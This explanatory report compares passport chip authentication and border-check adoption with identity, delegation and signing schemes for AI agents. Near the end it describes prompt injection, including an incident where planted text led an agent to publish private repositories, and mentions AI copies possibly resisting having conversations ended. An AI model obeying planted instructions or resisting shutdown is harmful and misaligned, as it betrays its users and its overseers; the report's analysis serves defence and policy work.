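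Some formats let the holder reveal only the claims in a credential that the verifier needs. The issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each claim, much like the separate hashes for each data group on a passport chip. The issuer mixes a random value into each hash so that a verifier can't uncover a hidden birth date by hashing every possible date. If the issuer included "over 18" as a separate claim, an agent could show a hotel that its user is over 18 without disclosing the user's name.

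The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised decentralised identifiers, and the IETF's OAuth group planned to submit a format for verifiable credentials with selective disclosure in July 2026. Work on these formats is further along than agreement on what an agent's credential should contain. Otsuka and colleagues found that the commercial products for issuing and verifying agent identities used incompatible formats, roots of trust and rules for delegation.

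### Payment mandates and company identifiers

A *payment mandate* is a signed record of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. In 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), developed with payment companies. Under AP2, as GLEIF describes it, the customer can either confirm a particular transaction or approve rules in advance for later purchases by the agent. The mandate is meant to let a merchant verify the customer's intent and to help settle who is responsible for a fraud or mistake. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework has a similar purpose. Visa's and Mastercard's systems for agent payments have handled real transactions since December 2025.

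In his World Economic Forum article, Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, says he thinks such transactions require proof of what an agent is and who deployed it, limits set by the person it acts for, and a way to trace every action to a real person who can withdraw the authority. He would build on passkeys, the sign-in method FIDO promotes as a replacement for passwords. In September 2026 he described AP2 and Verifiable Intent as contributions to open standards, with much of the work still to do.

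A signature made with Jane's passkey would be good evidence that somebody using her device approved a mandate, but weaker evidence that she understood it, especially if she approved general rules rather than a particular purchase.

Companies need something more, because a company acts through people and a payment provider has to know which people. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is an international code for identifying companies and other organisations. Its newer form, the *verifiable LEI*, is a signed credential that can also confirm a person's role in the organisation. GLEIF proposes to extend it to agents with an *Agent Mandate Credential*. In its example, a company wants an agent to move money between currencies:

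1. An issuer approved by GLEIF signs a credential that identifies the company.
2. A second credential identifies the company's chief financial officer and her role.
3. The officer signs a mandate that gives the agent's permitted actions, transaction limit and period of validity.
4. The agent sends all three credentials to a payment provider with its payment instruction.
5. The provider checks the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and checks that the payment falls within its terms.

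Of these schemes, this one is the most like the passport system. It has a short chain of certificates with a recognised body at the top, and a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees that body. But this chain ends in a permission, and the payment provider may still have to find out whether the company lets its chief financial officer approve payments of that size on her own.

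The verifiable LEI already exists, and GLEIF has tested it with the Bank for International Settlements, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*. The agent mandate is still a proposal. GLEIF has not yet defined its exact fields or decided whether an agent may pass its mandate to another agent, and payment providers have no standard interface for checking the chain. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft from October, also links an agent to a company through the company's human officers.

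### Certificates designed for agents

None of these schemes is designed to carry all five statements together. Otsuka and colleagues similarly found that no single standard covered an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement. They found standards most mature for authentication and least mature for long delegation chains.

They also found little detailed guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a separate initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

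*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single certificate that states which organisation owns the agent, what actions the agent may take, how many further delegations it may make, and its trust level from 0 to 4. It adds these fields to the certificate format that websites already use. An agent at level 0 should only read information. Level 3 allows payments, and level 4 allows irreversible actions if a human approves each one.

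Sharif's earlier draft, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (2026), includes the model's family and version, spending limits and a hash of the parent agent's certificate. It uses a score from 0 to 100 instead of a trust level, and the score falls by a set number of points an hour unless there is evidence of good behaviour. An agent that has a score of 62 and loses 3 points an hour would fall below 60, the threshold for "elevated" trust, within an hour.

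Combining so many statements is a problem because one certificate authority has to sign them all. It can check a company's registration, but it is much less able to know which model the company will be running later that day. A trust level is even harder to interpret because it mixes checks on the owner with the owner's decision to allow payments, so a seller who sees "level 3" cannot tell how careful the checks were.

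Both drafts mark their new fields as *non-critical*, so older software that doesn't recognise them will ignore them and accept the certificate. A payment system could therefore accept an agent's certificate without enforcing the agent's spending limit. If Sharif marked the fields as critical, older systems would reject the certificates altogether, which would make the format much harder to introduce.

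Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. No working group had adopted either of Sharif's drafts when they were last updated, one in July 2026 and the other in April. The April draft was due to expire on 10 October.

### Which model is running

In many cases, GLEIF doubts that a seller needs to identify the agent itself. An agent is made up of software that changes, so agreeing on a universal identity for one could take a long time. Meanwhile, it may be enough to know who controls the agent and what they have allowed it to do. This seems right for a payment provider deciding whether a payment is within a company's mandate. It helps less if somebody has tampered with a properly authorised agent, because the agent's keys and permissions will look the same as before.

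Ramil and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to a hash of its model and tracking its performance, because a sudden change in performance might reveal that the model was replaced. A hash can show that two copies of a model are identical, but a seller has no access to the copy the agent is using. Many operators don't either, because they rent access to a model from another company and have to trust that company to tell them which version is running.

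Nguyen and Husain built a prototype in which the organisation receiving a request checks the caller's setup. The caller's own certificate authority records the approved model, tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Each request includes a report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares the report with the record.

A simulation tested the design against 14 kinds of attack. Turning on all the protections, including checks on identity and permissions, raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84%. The checks on the agent's setup worked best against the attacks they were designed for. Without any protection, the system stopped none of the attempts to swap the model and 27% of the attempts to alter the system prompt, but with these checks it stopped them all.

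These results probably overstate what a receiver could achieve against a dishonest operator. In the simulation, the same process measured the agent and checked the measurement, so nobody could send a false report. A real receiver would need a reason to believe the report, such as a signature from tamper-resistant hardware. The setup checks also don't stop instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. Confirming which model is running doesn't establish what it will do either, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

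### Buying a train ticket

Suppose Jane asks an agent run by a company called Rail Helper to buy her a ticket to Leeds for no more than £80, on a train that arrives before 10 a.m. The agent orders one for £74. The table shows what the train company can check if the agent uses Web Bot Auth, and what it can check if Jane has approved an OAuth token through her account.

| What the train company wants to know | With Web Bot Auth | With an OAuth token |
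|---|---|---|
| Did the agent's key sign this order? | Yes, if the signature covers the contents of the order | Not from an ordinary token, which anyone holding it can use |
| Who operates the agent? | Whoever controls railhelper.example | Whoever registered with the train company as Rail Helper |
| Does the agent act for Jane? | Not shown | Yes, somebody signed in to her account and approved it |
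| May it spend £74? | Not shown | Yes, if the token includes a spending limit of at least £74 |
| Which model is it running? | Not shown | Not shown |

The agent could use both. The train company would then know that a request signed with Rail Helper's key came with a permission from Jane's account, but it wouldn't know whether Jane herself had given that permission.

It also would not know whether this was the ticket she wanted. If the agent misread the timetable and booked a train arriving at 11, every check in the table would give the same result. The token allows the agent to buy tickets up to a certain price, and a £74 ticket for the wrong train is within its terms. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying what a user meant among the problems that no current technology solves.

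A payment mandate could fill part of this gap. Jane could approve a mandate for one particular train, and the company could check the order against it. But she would first have to look at the train and confirm it, which is much of the work she wanted the agent to do.

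## Tying a credential to the one who presents it

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so the train company cannot tell whether Rail Helper's agent or someone else is using Jane's token. The token lacks *binding*, the link between a valid credential and the party presenting it.

A cinema ticket usually isn't tied to a particular person, so whoever holds it gets the seat. A passport can be tied to its holder in two steps. A secret key ties the signed data to one chip, and a photograph ties the chip to one person.

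### How a chip proves that it is not a copy

An exact copy of a chip passes passive authentication, because the signature is copied along with the data. Comparing the chip with the printed page can expose a copied chip in somebody else's booklet, but ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents Part 11* (2015) warns that this comparison does not prevent an exact copy of both.

In the early years of electronic passports, researchers showed publicly that a passport reader could accept a copied chip. Governments replied that this was not a big problem because the data still had to match the traveller's physical characteristics, according to *Privacy in RFID and mobile objects* (2013).

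*Active authentication*, one of the two ways to detect a copy, works as follows:

1. When the state makes the passport, it gives the chip its own pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory. The public key goes into data group 15, and the state signs its hash along with the others.
2. At the border, the reader sends the chip a random number, called a *challenge*.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key.
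4. The reader checks the answer with the chip's public key.

Suppose the chip has the same toy keys Bob had earlier, 7 private and 3 public, and that all results are remainders after dividing by 33. The reader sends the challenge 8. The chip raises 8 to the seventh power, which is 2,097,152, and answers with the remainder, 2. The reader raises 2 to the third power, gets 8, and accepts the chip. A copy without the private key could repeat a recorded answer, but if the next reader sends 9, the answer 2 still gives 8, not 9. A real challenge is eight bytes long, so it can take about 18 billion billion values.

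A copier cannot get around this test by putting new keys on the chip, because the state signed the hash of the original public key. The passport reader must also check the state's signature, or it would accept any chip with a matching key pair. The test also depends on the chip's memory protecting the private key, since anyone who extracted it could make a copy that passed.

In *Crossing Borders*, Hoepman, Hubbers and colleagues (2008) pointed out a privacy problem. The passport reader chooses the challenge, so a border authority could encode the place and time in it. The chip would sign that challenge like any other, and the authority could show the signature to others as proof that the passport had been there at that time.

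*Chip authentication* checks that a passport chip holds a secret key without having the chip sign anything. The chip has a permanent key pair, and the reader makes a temporary one. Each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same number.

In a toy version, the chip and the reader both start from 5 and take remainders after dividing by 23. The chip's private key is 7, and 5 to the seventh power leaves 17, its public key. The reader picks 3 as its private key, and 5 to the third power leaves 10, its public key. The chip then raises 10 to the seventh power, the reader raises 17 to the third power, and both get 14. They derive encryption keys from this shared number, so a chip without the private key cannot continue the session. A record of the session proves nothing to outsiders, because the reader could have made up the whole exchange.

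### Why some passports lack the copy check

Active and chip authentication are optional for border systems as well as for chips, and ICAO lists added complexity among their drawbacks.

The Government of Canada's *Technical information about Canadian ePassport* (2014) called chip copying an "insignificant issue", because the booklet's physical security features and passive authentication already protect against tampering. Canada still included active authentication as a precaution. The case for dismissing copying is fairly strong at a staffed border desk, where someone with a copied chip would also need a convincing booklet and a traveller who looked like the holder. It is weaker when a bank reads a customer's passport through a phone, because nobody at the bank handles the booklet.

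In the United States, the public worried more about strangers reading the chip. The Department of State's *Electronic Passport* (2005), the rule that introduced the American version, reports 2,335 public comments, about 98.5% of them negative. Most raised security or privacy concerns. The department added shielding to the cover and an access code that a passport reader derives from the printed page, but neither measure detects a copied chip, and the rule does not mention active authentication.

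American passports still appear to have no copy detection, according to Signicat's *Cloning Detection in Different Countries*, which uses the identity company's logs up to May 2025. Privacy by Design's *Passport Model Support Table* also lists none for the model introduced in 2021. Signicat found copy detection quite common elsewhere, including in 76% of the British passports in its data. Britain added it in 2015 or 2016, and adult passports there last ten years, so nearly all those issued without it should have expired by now.

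An officer may not notice whether a passport's chip has been tested for copying. Under ICAO's *System Requirements*, an inspection system can report success after checking the signature and, if the chip supports it, testing for a copy. A Canadian and an American passport can therefore produce the same message, although the system has confirmed only the Canadian chip as an original.

ICAO can make a chip feature compulsory, but replacing old passports takes years. Identity Week's *Deprecation of Basic Access Control (BAC)* reports that states must support a stronger form of access code from January 2027, while passports with the older form may circulate until 2038. The changes it lists do not include copy detection.

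### The link to a living person

Active authentication cannot expose a thief, because the thief has the original chip. In 2006, as European states began to issue electronic passports, Hoepman and colleagues wrote that passports had become so hard to forge that many criminal groups used genuine ones belonging to people who looked like their members. According to the researchers, states first put biometrics in travel documents to combat this look-alike fraud.

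The face comparison is a one-to-one check, in which an officer or a machine compares the traveller only with the photograph on the chip. This is simpler than searching a database for an unknown face. ICAO chose the face as the main biometric for use between countries. The chip stores an ordinary picture because there was no settled standard for mathematical summaries of faces.

A machine scores how alike the two faces are and accepts any score above a threshold. A strong look-alike may pass, but raising the threshold would turn away more honest travellers. Hoepman and colleagues thought politicians greatly overrated biometrics. They cited a Dutch enrolment trial of almost 15,000 people in which failure to capture usable biometrics was a significant problem, especially among the young and the elderly.

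A face is not secret, but it is still a useful link between a passport and its holder because travellers cannot lend it or present it at two desks at once. It also changes slowly enough for a photograph to remain usable for years.

### Hardware keys for agents

An agent's closest equivalent to a passport chip is secure hardware that signs challenges with a private key it never releases. Many agents rely instead on secrets that work from any computer. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI models to tools and data. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or similar tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. In one 2025 incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

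Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposes a separate program, the Agent Authenticator, that holds keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The design mainly concerns agents that write software, but it would work for Jane's ticket as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a pair of keys for use only with the train company, and produces signed evidence of how the machine protects the private key.
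2. Jane reads a plain-language mandate on her phone and signs it with her passkey.
3. The train company checks the evidence and the mandate. It then stores the agent's public key under Jane's account, as a credential that it can revoke separately from hers.
4. When the agent places an order, the train company sends a challenge. The authenticator checks the order against the mandate and signs the challenge, the order and a counter.
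5. If the mandate requires fresh approval for this kind of order, Jane sees a summary on her phone and approves that order alone.
6. The train company checks everything and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

The program that launches the agent also supplies the site's address for each signature, taking it from the live connection, so the language model cannot choose it. If somebody lures the agent to a fake train company's site, the agent has no key for that site, and the fake company cannot reuse a signature at the real one.

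A train company would not want to learn every manufacturer's way of describing its hardware, so Ganesan converts the evidence into four levels:

| Level | Protection for the key |
|---|---|
| 3 | A sealed-off part of a processor holds the key and also isolates the agent's code |
| 2 | Dedicated secure hardware holds the key, but other software on the machine could interfere with the agent |
| 1 | The operating system holds the key without separate hardware, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
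| 0 | Ordinary software holds the key |

These levels concern only the key and the machine, unlike the trust levels in Sharif's certificates. For example, a service could require both level 2 and human approval before an agent publishes software.

The evidence comes from *remote attestation*, in which a machine's hardware signs a report about its keys or software that someone elsewhere can check. At level 3, the report includes a measurement of the program that runs the agent, which the verifier can compare with that of an approved version. This resembles checking what is running, but it does not cover a model that another company hosts.

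Ganesan has not built the full system, so nobody has measured its speed, cost or usability, and the security analysis is informal. On most desktop computers, hardware can keep a key from leaving the machine but cannot prove which program asked it to sign. The authenticator has to check that in software, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. Services could also use hardware evidence to link an agent's activity across sites. Everyone has to trust the hardware and cloud companies that use their keys to vouch for the machines, much as a border authority trusts an issuing state.

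### No equivalent of a face

Even at level 3, the hardware key belongs to a machine. The machine's operator can move the agent to another machine or run a different agent on the same one. A passport chip has a much narrower use, and Canada permanently locks its chips after writing the holder's data.

Behaviour identifies an agent less reliably than a face identifies a passport holder because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a new configuration can change an agent's behaviour between enrolment and action. They define an AI's identity as a continuing relationship between what somebody declares it to be and what observers see it do. Monitoring that relationship might help an operator notice a fault, but a shop dealing with an agent for the first time has no past observations to compare with the declaration.

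Ganesan's design involves a face check only if Jane unlocks her passkey with her face. That check helps show that she approved the mandate, but it doesn't let the train company recognise the agent.

### A thousand copies under one key

Suppose Rail Helper runs a thousand copies of its ticket agent, all signing with one key. The credential still proves that Rail Helper's key signed each order, but not which copy placed it or how many copies there are. If one copy malfunctions, the train company cannot use the key to block it without blocking the other 999.

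Rail Helper could give each copy its own key. Otsuka and colleagues note that workload certificates can already distinguish thousands of running copies with the same configuration. But they argue that without hardware binding, nobody can enforce a limit of one copy per identity, because somebody could copy the credentials too.

Ganesan adds a counter to detect copied keys. Each signature must have a higher number than the last. Suppose somebody copies the key and the counter after order 41. The original and the copy then each sign an order numbered 42. When the second order arrives, the train company sees that the number has not risen and revokes the credential.

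The counter reveals a problem only after both the original and the copy have signed, and it does not show which is the original. Legitimate orders that arrive out of sequence could also cause a false alarm, so a busy operator would need to send them in order or use separate keys.

### The same agent after a model update

If Rail Helper moves its agent to a new model and keeps the same key, the credential still proves which operator's key signed the order and what Jane allowed, but it doesn't show that the new model is as reliable as the old one.

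Adding a hash of the model to the credential would reveal the change, but the hash would also change completely after a trivial correction to the model, and it would stay the same if the operator rewrote the agent's instructions. A passport photograph works better because a face usually stays recognisable after small changes.

Ganesan's mandate specifies the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, and the minimum level of protection, but not the model. It could therefore remain valid after an update, as long as the machine still passed attestation. That seems reasonable for a £74 train ticket, but a hospital that had tested one version of an agent would probably want its approval to lapse when the model or instructions changed.

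### An agent that starts helpers

Jane's agent might start one helper to compare fares and another to pay. If both helpers use the agent's key, the credential proves no more than it did for the thousand copies.

In Ganesan's design, if Jane's mandate allows helpers, each one gets its own key and mandate. As in other delegation schemes, the helper's mandate may only narrow Jane's. It also cannot allow weaker protection for the key. The same rule applies when work moves from a laptop to the cloud, where the agent gets a new key and the old one stays on the laptop. The train company can then tell which helper's key signed the order and trace its authority back to Jane, but it still doesn't know what the first agent told the helper to do.

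Passports have no equivalent, because travellers cannot issue passports to their companions.

### Instructions planted in a web page

Finally, suppose somebody hides instructions in a web page to buy a different ticket, and the agent follows them. This is called *prompt injection*. The credential still proves what it did before, and attestation can still succeed, because nobody has altered the agent's key, permissions or software.

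In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, an agent read a malicious post in a public project on the software site GitHub. It then read its user's private projects and published their contents. Its credential was genuine and covered every project the user could access.

Narrower permissions help more here than stronger binding. Ganesan thinks a mandate limited to named projects would have contained the incident. Based on published reports, not a test, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five past incidents involving agents or developers' credentials and contained the other two. An agent could still misuse a service its mandate permits. Jane could insist on approving every purchase, but she may stop reading the requests if there are too many.

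Border officers face a similar problem when a traveller is acting under threat. The passport is genuine and the face matches, but an officer can at least take the traveller aside and ask questions.

### What counts as one agent

If a thousand copies of an AI agent each have their own key, they might count as a thousand agents or as one agent running in many places. Arbel and colleagues raise the same question about Anthropic's efforts to align Claude, its AI model, with human values. "Claude" could mean the underlying model, each customised version or each conversation.

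Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. *Thin identity* ties an AI's actions to a responsible human, which keys and mandates can help do. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that the law needs thick identity because even careful owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents decide, so penalties for owners would not prevent all the harm. A penalty that set back an agent's own goals might deter it, but only if it fell on the right agent.

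They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, the authorities punish Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment will not deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily take the blame while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

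By this reasoning, copies of a model are one agent if they share all their goals, however many keys they have, and several if they pursue their own tasks at one another's expense. The distinction also matters for safety, because a copy with its own goals may have a reason to resist having its conversation ended. It has little reason to resist if all the copies share the same goals, since the others can carry on.

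An issuer cannot certify that copies of an AI share the same goals, because it has no reliable way to check. Arbel and colleagues instead propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation*, which humans would own and AIs would run. Every action in the company's name would need its digital certificate. An AI manager could give other AIs limited permission to use the certificate, but would risk the company's money and computing power if it chose badly. Companies that kept choosing badly would fail, so the survivors would tend to act like single agents with coherent goals. The law could then deal with the company without first deciding which copies belonged together.

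The idea does not require inspecting an AI's goals, but it depends on AI managers having fairly stable goals and protecting the company's resources to pursue them. Arbel and colleagues point out that today's agents adapt to costs and obstacles, but this is weaker evidence that a fine would deter them over months or years. A badly run company could also do a lot of damage before it failed. A company's certificate would have the same limit as Jane's mandate, because a manager misled by planted instructions could still use it.

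Most services can use a simpler count that suits their purpose. A train company, for instance, can limit requests by operator. If it offers each customer two cheap seats, it should count customers, because otherwise Jane could claim 2,000 seats by running a thousand agents.

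## Issuing credentials and checking them: uneven adoption

Secure keys and signed mandates help only if somebody checks them. ICAO likewise says that an electronic passport has little advantage over an ordinary one if border control does not authenticate the chip. Reports on the spread of electronic passports usually give the number of countries that issue them, which is a poor guide to how many check them.

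### Issuing, sharing and checking

A country can issue passports with signed chips, share the certificates that other countries need to check them, and check the signatures on foreign passports at its own borders. These tasks need different equipment and often fall to different departments, so a country can do one and neglect the others.

Issuing has spread furthest. According to ICAO (2025), 160 member states report that they issue electronic passports. About 90% of all passports in circulation are electronic, according to an ICAO presentation. Some of these electronic passports don't fully comply with Doc 9303. ICAO warns that this may create a false sense of security, because people regard electronic passports as the most secure kind.

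The usual measure of sharing is participation in ICAO's Public Key Directory (PKD), an online service through which participants share certificates and revocation lists.

| Date | PKD participants |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 8 |
| End of 2010 | 25 |
| End of 2013 | 39 |
| End of 2016 | 55 |
| June 2018 | 61 |
| End of 2020 | 75 |
| End of 2022 | 90 |
| End of 2025 | 107 |
| June 2026 | 110 |

The figures up to 2018 come from OSCE's *Passport to Security*. The later ones come from ICAO's list of joining dates, its *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), and a paper it prepared for aviation officials in Asia and the Pacific (2026).

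At the end of 2025, the PKD had 107 participants, of which 101 were ICAO member states. The other six were the United Nations, the European Union, the Southern African Development Community, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda. Biometric Update's *ICAO updates e-passport verification platform with advance biometrics sharing options* incorrectly reported that the PKD included 107 of ICAO's 193 member states.

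Participation in the PKD has been catching up with the issuing of electronic passports. In July 2011, fewer than a third of the 93 issuing states took part, according to SecureIDNews. By the end of 2025, 101 states took part, equal to about 63% of the number issuing.

This is only a rough measure, because countries can also exchange certificates directly, and those that join the PKD may not fully use it. ICAO has made it a priority to help participants "become active", which suggests that some were not. ICAO's own master list, a signed collection of country signing certificates it has accepted, covered 95 issuers at the end of 2025.

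In July 2024 ICAO wrote to the issuing states that had not joined the PKD, and seven replied. Their reasons included cost, lack of knowledge, and continuing discussions about which authority should be responsible. The annual fee for 2026 is about $18,400, which is small compared with the cost of issuing passports. The equipment and staff a country needs to use the PKD probably matter more.

There appears to be no published count of the states that check electronic passports. The closest figure comes from SecureIDNews, which used ICAO's data for July 2011 to report that only eight states read them at airports and borders. This figure isn't very reliable. SecureIDNews names Indonesia among the eight, but its table marks nine countries and leaves Indonesia out. SecureIDNews also reports that 15 states had automated gates that compared travellers with the biometrics on their passports, which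 is hard to reconcile with only eight reading the chips.

Border officers can read a chip without checking its signature. The United States was one of the eight, and its border officers could not fully check the signature on any passport.

Better statistics may not settle the question, because a country can download a certificate and never use it at a border. The PKD system that ICAO launched in March 2026 gives users reports only on uploads and downloads. In November 2025, ICAO's advisory group on travel documents still aimed to have more chips checked at borders, according to the *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025).

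### The United States

The United States was an early issuer of electronic passports and among the first eight participants in the PKD. It also made other countries issue them. The Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of certain countries visit the United States for a limited time without a visa, and a 2002 law required these visitors to carry passports with chips. Those countries have had to issue such passports since 2007, according to *Wyden, McCaskill Urge Customs and Border Protection to Turn On Anti-Forgery Features* (2018), a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

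The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was responsible for checking passports and bought 500 passport readers. GAO's January 2010 audit found that DHS had deployed only 237 of them, all in 2006, at 33 airports. It had put 212 in ordinary inspection lanes, 25 in training areas and none in secondary inspection areas. The 33 airports handled about 97% of Visa Waiver travellers, but most of their lanes had no reader, and American citizens mostly used those lanes.

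At a desk with a reader, the officer's computer ran these checks:

1. It compared the details on the chip with those on the printed page.
2. It hashed the data groups and compared the results with the list of hashes on the chip.
3. If a certificate was available, it used it to check the signature on the list.
4. It checked the expiry dates of the passport and the certificate.
5. If it had read the passport before, it compared the hash of the photograph with the one it had stored then.

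The last check could catch a photograph changed since the previous visit, but it was no use on a first visit. The computer never checked who had issued the certificate, so a forger's own key and certificate could have passed.

DHS had tested the missing step and knew how to do it. But the step needed a database of certificates from every issuing country, and DHS never decided which of its offices should run it. Officials also told GAO that chips were slow to read, which made the step seem less important.

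Funding was another obstacle. After the 2006 deployment, responsibility for the readers passed from the programme that had bought them to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that inspects travellers. CBP did not set aside funds to deploy the rest. In 2008 DHS gave it $11.4 million to put readers in every lane, and by the time of the audit CBP was planning to buy new readers and finish the deployment in fiscal year 2011.

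DHS accepted GAO's recommendations but thought the report understated what its officers could do. Since October 2008, officers at suitable workstations could view the State Department's record of an American passport, including the photograph. GAO agreed that this helped. For American passports, it may be a better defence than the chip, because altering a booklet does not change the State Department's record. But officers could not check foreign passports this way, including those from Visa Waiver countries, which the United States had required to put chips in their passports.

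In February 2018 Wyden and another senator, Claire McCaskill, complained to CBP that it still lacked the software to verify signatures. They asked it to work out the true cost with government specialists and to start authenticating electronic passports properly by 1 January 2019. CBP started doing so in June 2022, about 15 years after Visa Waiver countries first had to issue passports with chips.

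*Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, a later press release from the senator's office, reports the early results. CBP had validated more than 3 million passports from Visa Waiver countries, and it said the system had contributed to the arrests of 12 people with fraudulent documents. In each case, the system raised an alert and officers at secondary inspection confirmed the fraud. By then, CBP could check passports from every Visa Waiver country except Andorra.

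Twelve arrests in 3 million is one for every 250,000 passports. This doesn't show how much fraud the check prevented, because some people may have stayed away once they knew about it. It also doesn't show how many of the 12 an officer would have caught without it.

### Why checking came last

An issuing state pays for the chips and the signing equipment, but much of the security benefit goes to the countries its citizens visit. Visa Waiver countries still had a good reason to issue electronic passports, because they needed them to keep visa-free travel to the United States. It was also easy to see whether a country had complied, whereas a foreign passport office can't see whether an American officer checks a passport's digital signature.

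A country that started checking early also got less for its money. Few travellers had passports with chips at first, and the certificates needed to check those chips were hard to get. Each new issuer or PKD participant made a passport reader more useful, so countries were tempted to wait for others.

Border agencies deal with the delays from slow checks every day. If checking a chip added ten seconds to an inspection, then at CBP's rate of one arrest for every 250,000 passports, officers would spend almost 700 extra hours for each arrest. This could still be worthwhile, depending on whom they arrested and how many forgers the check deterred. But supervisors can't see that deterrence when they weigh it against the queue in front of them.

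DHS failed to choose an office for its certificate database, and the replies to ICAO's 2024 letter suggest that other countries had the same difficulty. To check passports from abroad, a border agency must obtain certificates from foreign passport offices and keep them up to date. This work doesn't naturally fall to either the agency that inspects passports or the one that issues them.

In a 2026 paper, ICAO says that Doc 9303 makes electronic authentication mandatory. The same paper urges PKD participants to "redouble their efforts" to make full use of the directory, which suggests that the requirement alone has not been enough. ICAO made a similar appeal in an earlier paper in mid-2019, when the PKD had 66 participants.

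The rules are also weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. ICAO's separate rules on border procedures recommend but do not require joining the PKD, although participants must upload their certificates. Doc 9303 covers the passport itself at length but has no dedicated section on how inspection systems should behave. In November 2025, ICAO's advisory group agreed to start work on one.

### What a chip offers without a full check

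Chips were useful even before border officers could fully check them. GAO thought seeing the stored photograph and details would help officers detect impostors and altered pages.

Chips also made automated gates possible, and the Biometrics Institute credits electronic verification with helping border authorities process travellers faster. No officer handles the booklet at a gate, so the border agency has to rely on the chip, and ICAO calls authentication vital for any automated system. Gates gave border agencies a stronger incentive to pay for the check, because the agency that pays also gets the shorter queues.

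But an unchecked chip can make a false passport more convincing. An officer who sees the same face on the page and on the screen may stop looking for faults in the printing, although a forger could have put the same photograph in both places. At the American desks, the computer showed an error when it found a mismatch, so a false passport with consistent data might have produced no warning. It is unclear how often this happened. An inspection system can reduce the risk by displaying a clear notice that it has not checked who signed the data.

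### Which AI agents sign their requests

For AI agents, issuing, sharing and checking correspond roughly to signing requests, publishing keys and verifying signatures. The best adoption figures are for Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing web requests, and most come from companies that sell protection against automated traffic.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the index found no documented policy of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six identified themselves to websites much as the Chrome browser does and used home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's.

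Google and Amazon also sign some traffic, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls the practice experimental. Amazon runs a service on which other companies can build agents, and it signs those agents' browser traffic with the service's own key. A site can tell from the signature that a request came through Amazon, but not which customer's agent sent it. Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for customers.

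Meta began signing some requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. The evidence comes from Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot protection. He saw signatures from at least two Meta programs: Muse, a personal agent that browses and shops for its users, and a crawler, which collects web pages. Segura gave no count but said the number of signed requests was still relatively small.

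Meta's decision matters because a few operators send so much of the agent traffic. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that two companies' agents sent most of the requests the firm observed in one month. The issuing of electronic passports is less concentrated. The United States, the largest issuer, had produced about a fifth of them by July 2011.

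A count of operators can therefore be misleading. Suppose ten operators run agents and one sends 60% of the requests. If the other nine sign all their requests and the largest signs none, 90% of operators sign but only 40% of requests are signed.

Operators' key directories also have no equivalent of the PKD's list of participants, and nobody seems to publish a count of them. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, makes operators register their directories before it treats their requests as verified. In October 2025 it published a format for lists of these directories, so that sites would not have to find each one separately.

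An operator can sign requests without doing much to help sites check the signatures. At the end of October 2026, Meta's public documentation for its crawlers explained only how to check internet addresses. It did not mention signatures or a key directory, although DataDome had already found a way to validate the signatures.

### Which websites check

Companies that handle traffic for websites do most of the verification, so one company's decision can cover many sites. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of ways to recognise AI agents that browse the web, reports that bot-detection companies have started to use Web Bot Auth.

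A website can check agents' signatures itself. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a way for sites to publish their terms for agents, and its prototype verifies signatures and performs three other tasks in about 550 lines of code. Checking a signature on a web request doesn't require a special reader or an officer's time, so cost is a weaker excuse for not checking than it was at passport control.

A site can still make DHS's mistake of checking only part of the chain. A verifier that stores operators' keys must record which address each key came from. Otherwise, as Rijo explains, it might attribute a request to an operator whose keys it never fetched.

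As with borders, no one appears to have published a count of the websites that verify signatures. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which tracks AI traffic and impersonation on more than 5,000 sites, might be a good starting point.

Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026) reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites. Of these, 65.3% let all ten in and only 2.4% were fully protected. The test measured whether sites block bots. It doesn't show whether they check signatures, since a site could verify every signature it receives and still admit visitors without one. DataDome also has an interest in making websites look poorly protected. Still, the result suggests that on most popular sites an agent loses little by not signing.

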